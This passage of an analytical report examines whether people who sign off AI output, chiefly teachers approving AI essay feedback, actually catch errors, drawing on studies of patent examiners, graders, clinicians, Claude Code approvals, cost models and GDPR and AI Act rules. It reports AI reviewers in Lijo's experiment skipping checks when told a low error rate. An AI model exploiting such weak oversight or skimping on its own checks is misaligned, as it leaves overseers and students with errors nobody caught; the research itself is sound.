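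Two other features limit how far it applies to teachers. The testers worked in a test environment, so a wrong approval could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the figures suggest that people rarely catch what software misses. The testers had refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through.

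Users look harder at some requests than at others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before it starts work, they reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. A user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors users found. But it does show that users of the same product can give requests real consideration when the requests are less frequent and cover something larger.

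### Fewer hours for each patent application

The best evidence on time per item comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application and reduces that number by 10% to 15% with each promotion. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used this rule to study 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

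They followed the same examiners from one grade to the next, which avoids comparing strict people with lenient ones. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so a promoted examiner does not start to receive better inventions. The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the share of applications granted across all fields.

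| Examiner's grade | Hours per application (AI field) | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GS-13 with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
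| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

The grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points from the lowest grade to the highest, depending on the model, compared with an overall grant rate of 68%. The time allowed falls by about half over the same promotions.

This is probably because refusing a patent takes more work than granting one. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant it. Obviousness is the hardest ground to establish and may require the examiner to piece together several earlier documents. As examiners rose through the grades, obviousness made up a smaller share of their rejections, and they contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted. A teacher using Canvas is in a similar position. Sending the AI's draft feedback takes one click, while correcting it means reading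 the essay, finding the fault and typing the change.

Frakes and Wasserman could not observe which patents were wrongly granted. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they offer some support for this, since owners were less likely to pay to renew patents that examiners granted at higher grades. They measured something close to an acceptance rate. But because applications were assigned largely by chance, a jump in that rate after a promotion is better evidence about the examiner than a single acceptance rate would be.

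A bigger difficulty is that the last two promotions also bring lighter supervision, because examiners gain the authority to sign their own decisions. In the model that allows for experience, those two promotions account for 5.8 points of the 10.8-point rise but only about a fifth of the lost hours. Part of the rise may therefore come from examiners no longer expecting anyone to review their work. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where formal supervision did not change, and then fell gradually as examiners spent longer in each grade. For supervision to explain this pattern, supervisors would have had to relax on the day of each promotion and then slowly become stricter, which seems unlikely. But in a later comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman caution that the effects of promotion and experience are very hard to separate, especially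 at the lower grades.

These examiners still had 23 hours for an application in artificial intelligence after the cuts, and they could save time by searching less. But a teacher needs six minutes just to read a 1,500-word essay, so a cut from ten minutes to five would force them to skip part of it.

A small experiment with radiologists comes closer to measuring missed errors. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The number of scans with a major miss rose from 6 out of 60 to 16 out of 60. This experiment did not involve AI. The pathology experiment did, and time pressure made experts rely on the AI more but did not increase how often its advice overturned a correct judgement. So there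 is good evidence that haste makes people miss things in their own reading, but weaker evidence that it makes them miss a machine's mistakes.

### The fiftieth submission

Canvas records when each piece of work is marked, so marks from the start of a pile can be compared with marks from the end. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) makes this comparison for a large American university between 2014 and 2022. Its main sample has 10 million marks that people gave without AI drafts.

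The 50th to 60th submissions a grader marked scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjustment for the students' earlier grades and other characteristics. That difference would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite, even when the scores were the same. Students whose work was marked later were more likely to ask for a regrade, though by well under one percentage point.

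The regrade result is weaker than it looks because Pei and colleagues define a submission's place in the grading order by the last time the grader changed its mark. If a student complains and the grader raises the mark a week later, that submission moves to the end of the order. Complaints would then cluster at the end even if every grader stayed alert. Graders may also leave the weakest or most confusing work until last, which would lower the later scores.

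The students' surnames provide a better test. Canvas sorts submissions alphabetically by default, and many graders follow that order. Students near the end of the alphabet did worse when graders followed the default order than when they marked in a more or less random one. When graders worked backwards from Z, students near the start did worse instead. Neither complaints nor weak work can easily explain that reversal. The gap is small, though, at about 0.6 points out of 100, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students with surnames later in alphabetical order*.

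Later students received lower marks, so the graders' standards drifted, but a teacher who had stopped checking AI drafts would leave the marks unchanged. Someone who marks from scratch has to give every student a mark, however tired they are. Pei and colleagues also removed assignments on which graders spent less than five seconds per submission on average, which made sense for their purposes but excluded the marking that most resembled rubber-stamping.

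### Warnings that clinicians stop heeding

Repetition also occurs in medical software, which shows doctors reminders about recommended care, such as an overdue vaccine, and warnings about drugs that interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million such alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

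Clinicians who received more reminders per visit acted on a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in that share. If clinicians who get two reminders per visit act on 30% of them, the model predicts about 21% for those who get three and about 15% for those who get four. Separately, the share acted on fell by another 10% in relative terms for each five-percentage-point increase in the proportion of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

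The amount of work had no detectable effect. Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments over the year were about as likely to heed a reminder as the others, although a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular afternoon was. Ancker and colleagues also did not find that clinicians grew used to a new reminder over time, but they could test this on only six reminders and 46 clinicians.

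They compared clinicians with one another, so they cannot show that the same doctor heeds fewer reminders on days with more of them. Other research is mixed. An earlier review they cite found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. In another study, the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than ten, but that comparison relies partly on the nurses' own reports.

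A doctor who ignores a reminder is more like a teacher who ignores a flag to check a mark than one who approves a draft. If teachers respond to flags as these clinicians responded to reminders, they may give each flag less attention when a system flags three quarters of a class, as AlGhamdi's did, than when it flags five papers.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

Many people explain results like these by decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which found that judges in Israeli parole hearings granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break.

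Critics soon offered less dramatic explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely get parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) showed with simulations that sensible planning could produce part of the pattern. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end most sessions with refusals. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the debate has been about the size of the effect, and that an unpublished follow-up found a weaker one.

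The idea has still spread widely in medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites the parole result as a demonstration of it, along with a study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) collects 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One of the largest of these studies covers 605,835 company earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day.

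Andersson and colleagues argue that in most of this literature, a researcher who looks at the data first can present almost any trend as fatigue, because a tired doctor might prescribe more or fewer drugs, or take longer or finish sooner. The order of cases may also be misleading, because clinics often schedule different kinds of patient at different times of day. Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and a journal accepted the plan before they ran the main tests.

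Their data came from a Swedish telephone service where nurses judge how urgently a caller needs care. They compared nurses who had been working since the morning with nurses who had just started the afternoon shift, over the same period. Calls went to whichever nurse was free, so both groups should have dealt with similar callers. They also compared judgements made just before and just after a break in a busy run of calls.

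The researchers expected that, if fatigue mattered, tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and rate calls as more urgent, which is the safe choice. Neither happened. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under the predicted effect. This is much better evidence than most studies that report fatigue effects provide, and it counts against any general rule that people decide worse after a few hours.

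The study by Andersson and colleagues is not strong evidence that teachers would keep checking AI drafts. The nurses were speaking to worried callers and had no ready-made answer to approve, so they could hardly skip a case. The study also measured how the nurses' ratings shifted without establishing which ratings were right. Andersson and colleagues accept that there could still be weaker effects, or effects in particular settings.

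### Why a better AI may be harder to check

People find rare things less reliably than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a simple version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they may also need stronger evidence before they report a find.

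Some of these misses were probably hasty clicks. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity almost disappeared, although later experiments with harder searches found that it could persist despite corrections. The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same images in a batch where half showed cancer.

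*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting how much material reaches human reviewers, applies this to AI. As a model improves, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of the remaining errors. A teacher who approves 30 drafts a week from an AI that gets one in 100 wrong will receive a faulty draft about once every three weeks. After a month of correct drafts, careful reading may start to feel like wasted effort.

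A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean that more errors reach students. The table applies the miss rates from the picture search to 1,000 AI comments, purely as an illustration.

| Share of comments that are wrong | Wrong comments | Share missed | Wrong comments sent to students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Moving from the second AI to the third lowers the catch rate from 84% to 70%, but students receive 3 wrong comments instead of 16. The school would have to approve more than 5,000 comments from the third AI before 16 errors got through. That could happen if the school responded to the improvement by using AI drafts in every course. More generally, Naito points out that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

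The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. As models improve, obvious slips such as a wrong name are likely to disappear first, leaving plausible misreadings of the student's argument. The online workers who checked emissions figures missed most of the errors that took understanding to find. An AI that made only such errors would be harder to check, even if it made errors just as often. Picture searches do not capture this difficulty, because the tool people are looking for looks the same whether it is rare or common.

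### Habit or earned trust

People may also have good reason to check less. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests, and most of those requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company's evidence about experienced users also favours this explanation over fatigue.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's habits changed as they used an AI agent more. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. For Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December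 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Vigilance explains only part of the rise in interruptions. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, while 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction. People who kept seeing the agent make mistakes may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data do not show how many errors either group missed, so giving the agent more freedom could reflect sound judgement, complacency or both.

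Programmers can learn how far to trust an AI more easily than teachers can. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, so the programmer finds out that approving it was a mistake. A wrong comment on an essay produces no error message, and the student may never complain. A teacher who has approved 2,000 comments without a complaint has therefore learned much less about the AI than a programmer who has run 2,000 of its commands.

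### Which effect matters most for feedback

Less time for each draft is probably the most serious of the three. The patent study best combines scale and realism, and its task is fairly close to checking feedback, since an expert reads a long text, compares it with a standard and has to justify any objection. Lighter supervision may account for part of the result, but radiologists also missed more when they read at double speed. Reviewers also can't check a comment against an essay they had no time to read.

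Rarer errors come second. The experiments on them are in some respects cleaner than the patent study, because the researchers controlled how often targets appeared and knew which ones people missed. The mammography result makes it hard to attribute the effect just to bored volunteers. But all of this evidence concerns pictures, and it may not carry over fully to a teacher who also reads each comment for other reasons, such as its tone.

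The effect of a long run of approvals is the least certain, even though some of the evidence comes from settings closest to the review of AI feedback. The Canvas records show real graders drifting, but towards harsher marks, and the surname gap is small. Claude Code's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command, but perhaps because of who they were. The Swedish study, which has a stronger design, shows no sign of fatigue. Reviewers may give the 60th draft less attention than the first, but if they do, the cause may be a shortage of time rather than tiredness.

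These results cannot show how much the catch rate falls with every ten extra drafts, because they measure different things (patents granted, marks given, tools missed) and the three effects may well reinforce one another. Spreading 120 drafts over four evenings gives a department's teachers shorter runs, but no more time per draft unless their total hours also increase.

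## How much checking can a reviewer with limited time do?

A reviewer with limited time can skim every draft or check a few properly. If we assume how quickly the reviewer finds errors, we can calculate how many each plan would catch. The same calculation shows why even a sensible teacher who is neither tired nor biased would check less as the AI improves. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly teachers find errors in AI feedback, so most of the numbers below are assumptions.

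### The capacity condition

Proper review is possible only if the work fits into the time available. Naito writes this as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one proper check takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If p is the share of items that are wrong and d is the catch rate, the number of errors that get past the reviewer is V × p × (1 − d). The institution sees only the other V × p × d, which its reviewers correct.

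Suppose a lecturer has AI-drafted comments on 150 essays and five hours in which to approve them. The table gives the starting values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Essays to review | 150 | Assumed |
| C | Time available | 300 minutes | Assumed |
| L | Time for a full check | 13 minutes | Borrowed from an expert's pace at Michigan |
| p | Share of drafts that are wrong | 10% | Assumed |
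| d | Catch rate of a full check | 95% | Assumed |

The 13-minute figure comes from Lu and colleagues, whose expert spent more than 13 hours on 60 essays. It is only a rough guide, because the expert had no AI comments to read and a lecturer with a shorter rubric could work faster.

The 10% is also a simplification, because the feedback on an essay can be partly wrong. In the Michigan trial, the AI disagreed with the expert on about five of the 35 items per essay, so with a rubric that detailed, nearly every draft of feedback would contain something to correct.

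Fully checking all 150 essays would take 32.5 hours, and the lecturer has five. In that time, the lecturer can either spend two minutes on every essay or check 23 fully and approve the other 127 unread.

An AI draft does not necessarily reduce L. In the Princeton course, Mahinpei and colleagues found that assistants spent 10.55 seconds longer per answer on the feedback stage when a draft appeared, partly because they commented on more answers. This added about four hours over the 1,410 answers with drafts.

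### Two minutes for everyone, or 13 minutes for a few

To compare the two plans, we need to know how the catch rate grows with time. A common assumption is

d = 1 − e^(−kt)

where t is the number of minutes spent on a draft and k measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. The curve comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects. It applies if each minute of looking gives the same chance of finding an error that is still there. For 13 minutes to catch 95% of errors, k must be about 0.23 per minute. The lecturer then finds about 21% of the remaining errors in each minute. The first minute therefore catches 21% of all the errors, while the thirteenth adds only about 1%.

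On this curve, the lecturer finds errors fastest in the first minutes on each essay, and so should spread the time over as many essays as possible. Spending two minutes on each essay would catch 37% of errors, or about 5.5 of the 15. Fully checking 23 essays picked at random would catch about 2.2.

But a lecturer may be unable to find anything until they have read the essay, which takes about six minutes for 1,500 words. The last column of the table is for a lecturer who catches nothing in the first six minutes but still catches 95% after 13 minutes.

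| Plan for the five hours | Errors caught if checking works from the first minute | Errors caught if the first six minutes find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on all 150 essays | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 minutes on 75 essays | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 minutes on 30 essays | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 13 minutes on 23 essays | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The ranking reverses, and the two-minute skim becomes worthless. The best plan is now to give about 30 essays ten minutes each, though it still misses more than 12 of the 15 errors. The ranking of the two original plans reverses well before fruitless reading reaches six minutes. Full checks of 23 essays catch more errors than the two-minute skim once it exceeds about 1.4 minutes.

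Real feedback probably contains both errors that are visible in the comment itself and misreadings that a reviewer can find only by checking the comment against the essay. If the 15 errors were split evenly between the two kinds, the two-minute skim would catch about 2.8 and the full checks would still catch about 2.2. The skim would look slightly better in a count of corrections, even though it would catch none of the misreadings.

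All these figures are slightly generous because they leave no time for corrections. If each correction took five minutes, fixing 5.5 drafts would take nearly half an hour of the five hours.

### How long a check is worth making

So far the five hours have been fixed. A lecturer who can choose how long to spend has to weigh the time against the harm that an error would do. Let q be the cost of one minute of the lecturer's time and K the cost of an error that reaches a student. With the original curve, the expected cost of each draft is

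q × t + K × p × e^(−kt)

The first part is the cost of checking, and the second is the expected cost of an error that escapes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the second part by more than q. The reduction is about k × K × p at the start and shrinks as t grows, so the best time is

t = (1/k) × ln(kKp/q)

or zero if kKp is no larger than q. In the second case, even the first moment of checking costs more than it is expected to save.

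With the values above and 10% of drafts wrong, the lecturer should check only if an escaped error does at least as much harm as losing 43 minutes of the lecturer's time. Spending two minutes per essay is best if the harm equals 69 lost minutes, and spending the full 13 minutes is best only if it equals about 14.5 lost hours.

That last figure raises a doubt about the capacity condition. A wrong comment could easily do 14.5 hours' worth of harm if it leads to an undeserved fail, but a misplaced remark about paragraphing could not. A university that requires the same full check for every comment may be requiring more checking than most comments are worth, so it makes sense to set L separately for final marks and for comments on first drafts.

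*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) independently derive the same formula, apart from differences in notation and detail. Both papers are mainly theoretical.

### Why a better AI gets less checking

The best checking time depends on p, so it falls as the AI improves. The next table assumes that a missed error is as bad as losing two hours of the lecturer's time, and that the lecturer can spend the full checking time the formula gives.

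| Share of drafts that are wrong | Best time per essay | Time for 150 essays | Catch rate | Wrong comments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 minutes | 18.6 hours | 82% | 5.4 |
| 10% | 4.4 minutes | 11.0 hours | 64% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 1.4 minutes | 3.5 hours | 28% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3.0 |

Each time the AI's error rate halves, the best check becomes three minutes shorter, until it reaches zero. As Lijo points out, students gain nothing from the first two halvings. The lecturer stops checking at the same level of remaining risk whatever the AI's initial error rate, so the whole benefit goes to saving the lecturer time. Fewer errors reach students only once the AI is good enough to go unchecked.

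In the last row, the lecturer rubber-stamps everything, yet students receive fewer wrong comments than in any other row or in the five-hour example, where 9.5 wrong comments got past the two-minute check. If the lecturer spent the five hours checking the better AI's comments anyway, they would catch about one of its three errors.

This comparison leaves out the other aims of sign-off and assumes that the better AI's mistakes are neither more harmful nor harder to find than the other AI's.

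The lecturer also has to know that the error rate is 2%, and estimating that rate requires properly checking a sample of the drafts.

### When the student bears the cost

The value of K depends on whether it measures harm to the student or trouble for the lecturer. Suppose a wrong comment does the student harm equivalent to two hours of the lecturer's time, but the lecturer expects only 40 minutes of trouble from it because students rarely complain. Checking becomes worthwhile only when K reaches 43 minutes, so the lecturer's best choice is to approve every draft unread, even with 10% of them wrong. A university that cared about the harm to students would want the lecturer to spend 4.4 minutes checking each essay.

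*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in general. In its model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, while the institution has its own view of what success and failure are worth. Even though no one in the model is biased or mistaken about the AI, a better AI can make some workers' work less valuable to the institution, because they hand over more and check less than the institution would like.

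Huang and colleagues also show that a small change in how well a worker checks, or a slightly better AI, can make the worker switch abruptly from doing the whole task by hand to handing it all to the AI.

The essay example also has a jump in checking time if the first six minutes of reading find nothing. A check of one or two minutes is then pointless, so the lecturer should either approve the draft unread or spend about ten minutes on it. If an escaped error counts as a loss of two hours, checking becomes worthwhile when about 10.2% of drafts are wrong. A lecturer with 25 hours to spare would check everything and send about 3 wrong comments if the AI is wrong 11% of the time, but would check nothing and send 15 if it is wrong 10% of the time. The slightly better AI makes the feedback much worse for students, although the lecturer is slightly better off by their own reckoning.

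An institution can try to restore checking by raising the stakes for the lecturer, but it has to raise them further as the AI improves. On the original curve, a lecturer will spend two minutes per essay on an AI that is wrong 10% of the time if a missed error loses them 69 minutes. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a missed error has to lose them 344 minutes, or nearly six hours. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly find that the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

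There is some evidence that people respond to better AI in this way. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an older experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker one, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert. Both the formula and complacency would predict the drop in effort, but the recruiters with the better AI did not improve with practice, which looks more like complacency than careful calculation.

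### Reviewers with a queue

The loss from spending a minute on checking, q, also depends on how much other work is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that receives tasks at random times, reviews AI drafts of them, and has to redo some of the work when it misses an error. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the tasks behind it, so q rises as the queue grows.

Their reviewer first glances at each draft and judges how likely it is to be wrong, then applies the formula to that draft alone. Drafts below a certain risk get no check. In one of their illustrations, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the cut-off from a risk of about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong gets a check before this change but not after it, just when there are more such drafts. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism, but the cut-off could plausibly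 rise in the same way for any team that is busiest when its cases are hardest.

A lecturer usually has a fixed pile of essays and a deadline rather than a stream of new tasks, but the shortage of time has much the same effect. If missing an error is as bad as losing two hours, the formula gives 4.4 minutes of checking per essay, or 11 hours in total. With only five hours available, the lecturer has to treat each minute as about 1.7 times as valuable.

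A lecturer who is short of time can catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss by judging the risk of each draft and concentrating on the riskiest. If they could pick out 50 essays that contained 12 of the 15 errors, they would catch about nine by spending six minutes on each, compared with 5.5 by spending two minutes on every essay. But they would have to recognise the risky drafts at a glance, which may not be possible when the comments are fluent, and they would catch none of the errors if each took more than six minutes to find.

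Bartolucci and Vivo also allow for errors that no amount of review will find. My example leaves these out, so it may overstate what even a 13-minute check achieves.

In their model, an AI tool saves labour only if the time spent on review, plus the expected time spent fixing the errors that get through, is less than the time needed to do the work by hand. In the rushed example, about 6% of essays go out with a wrong comment. If each of those led to an hour-long regrade, the rework would add an average of nearly four minutes per essay to the two minutes of checking.

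Most students would probably not come back about a wrong comment. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI tool appears to save more time than it does when its errors burden people outside the team that measures the time. If a student spends an evening rewriting a sound paragraph because of a wrong comment, no workload survey of lecturers would record that time.

Even a tool that passes this test can make people wait longer, because a few escaped errors take a very long time to fix and hold up everything else. In one illustration, the AI reduces the average time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but it shortens waits only if the manual team would be busy more than 76% of the time. A department might see the same pattern if its ordinary marking became faster but its appeals took weeks.

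### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

The formula uses the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose the lecturer thinks 5% of drafts are wrong when 10% are, and an escaped error again does two hours' worth of harm. The lecturer spends 1.4 minutes per essay instead of 4.4 and saves about 7.5 hours over the class. But twice as many wrong comments go out, 10.8 instead of 5.4, and the extra ones do nearly 11 hours' worth of harm, which a manager who looked only at the lecturer's hours would miss.

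Lijo shows that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much spends no more time than one who judges it correctly and lets through at least as many errors. On the exponential curve, trusting the AI too little does less harm than trusting it too much by the same factor, because extra checking time is usually less harmful than extra missed errors.

Lijo then tested two of the predictions on AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies. Some briefs had one deliberately planted wrong figure. The model could look up lines of the companies' published accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

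When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was not gradual, which is what the formula recommends. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in every review. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. An all-or-nothing policy would make more sense for essays if a lecturer has to read the whole essay before finding anything.

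In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told some reviewers that the rate was 3%. They looked up about seven fewer lines on average, and 22.5% of their briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when they knew the true rate. They missed these errors because they didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. In all 20 reviews where a reviewer did look up such a line, the reviewer corrected the figure.

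This is one model with its costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how a lecturer would behave. People can also look at the right passage and still accept a wrong answer, as the experiments on displayed scores suggest. But many institutions could give their reviewers a figure like the 3%, for example by quoting a vendor's accuracy rate from easier material. A warning may not be enough to correct it. Lijo told a further group of reviewers to treat claims about the AI's track record as unverified, and in 26 of their 40 reviews they noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

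## Do rules that require human review produce real review?

A lecturer who is little affected by an error has good reason to approve AI drafts without reading them, so governments and institutions often try to require review. Most of their rules require a person to be involved but are much less specific about what that person has to read. In well-documented cases from insurance, mortgage lending and welfare, people followed the rule and approved almost everything.

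### Review as a way out of stricter rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. With several exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A final mark that prevents a student from getting a degree would probably count as significant, unlike a comment on a first draft.

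If a lecturer approves each mark, the university can argue that the decision is not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply. It can argue this even if the lecturer reads nothing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European regulators, who address this problem by saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the outcome.

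Courts have also started to examine whether human review is real. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. That year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. By that reasoning, an AI mark that lecturers nearly always adopt might itself count as an automated decision, even if a person signs off every mark. But the ruling concerned credit, and it is uncertain how far it applies to marking.

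The UK has put the test into its legislation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the UK rules apply when a significant decision about a person is made without meaningful human involvement. These rules have been looser since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Parliament replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards. The person must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

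A British university therefore gains less from a token reviewer than it used to, because it can often automate the decision openly. But it still avoids the safeguards if its reviewers' involvement counts as meaningful. The ICO's test of real influence, described earlier, is meant to stop organisations from claiming this too easily. The regulator put updated guidance out for consultation in March 2026. In a draft assessment of that guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

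### Review as a duty under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not offer the same way out. It puts extra duties on systems classified as "high-risk" based on their intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement cannot change that purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the duties just by telling teachers to approve every mark.

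Four uses in education are on the high-risk list:

- deciding who is admitted to an institution or assigned to it;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
- judging what level of education someone should receive;
- monitoring students for cheating in tests.

Under the draft guidelines, evaluating learning outcomes includes proposing grades that count towards a final result, but not giving feedback that only helps students improve. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the borderline example of an assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. The report supports learning, but the teacher also uses it to decide grades, so the assistant is high-risk. A tool that comments on first drafts and does not influence grades would fall outside the Act's oversight duty, although many of the comments teachers sign off are of this kind.

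The duties for these uses do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A private school could keep using an old marking tool indefinitely, while a state school would probably have to comply by 2030. It is unclear whether a routine change of language model would count as a significant design change.

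Vendors also have no agreed specification for adequate oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

When the duties do apply, the vendor will have to design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says overseers must be able to do things such as understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The school or university will have to choose overseers with "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

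Support could well include time, but neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum workload. Neither requires anyone to check each mark, and the overseer only has to be able to intervene. By contrast, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

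The school must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the software records when a teacher opens and approves each draft, an inspector could find approvals that took two seconds. But the European Commission text does not require anyone to record what the reviewer read.

The legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the vendor and will be hard to enforce. It also argues that this focus on vendors does too little to address how design and context cause the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the marking screen, but the head of department decides whether the teacher has 30 or 120 drafts to approve that evening.

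### Exam regulators, schools and software

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in a 2024 policy paper on AI that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules call for human judgement. This requirement means a person must take part in the marking, but it doesn't specify how closely they must check a mark that an AI has suggested.

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, is more specific about coursework that teachers mark themselves. Its guidance lets teachers use an AI tool, but a person must review each piece of work in full and decide what mark it deserves, regardless of the tool's output. Of the rules considered here, this comes closest to requiring real checking. The exam boards also moderate samples of coursework marks. Moderation can reveal wrong marks, but it would not detect a teacher who approved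 accurate AI marks without reading the work.

In Texas, an automated engine assigns most scores without human sign-off, which Ofqual's rule would forbid for an exam in England. Yet Texas can report how often its engine agrees with an independent human reader, which a school that relies on sign-off usually can't do.

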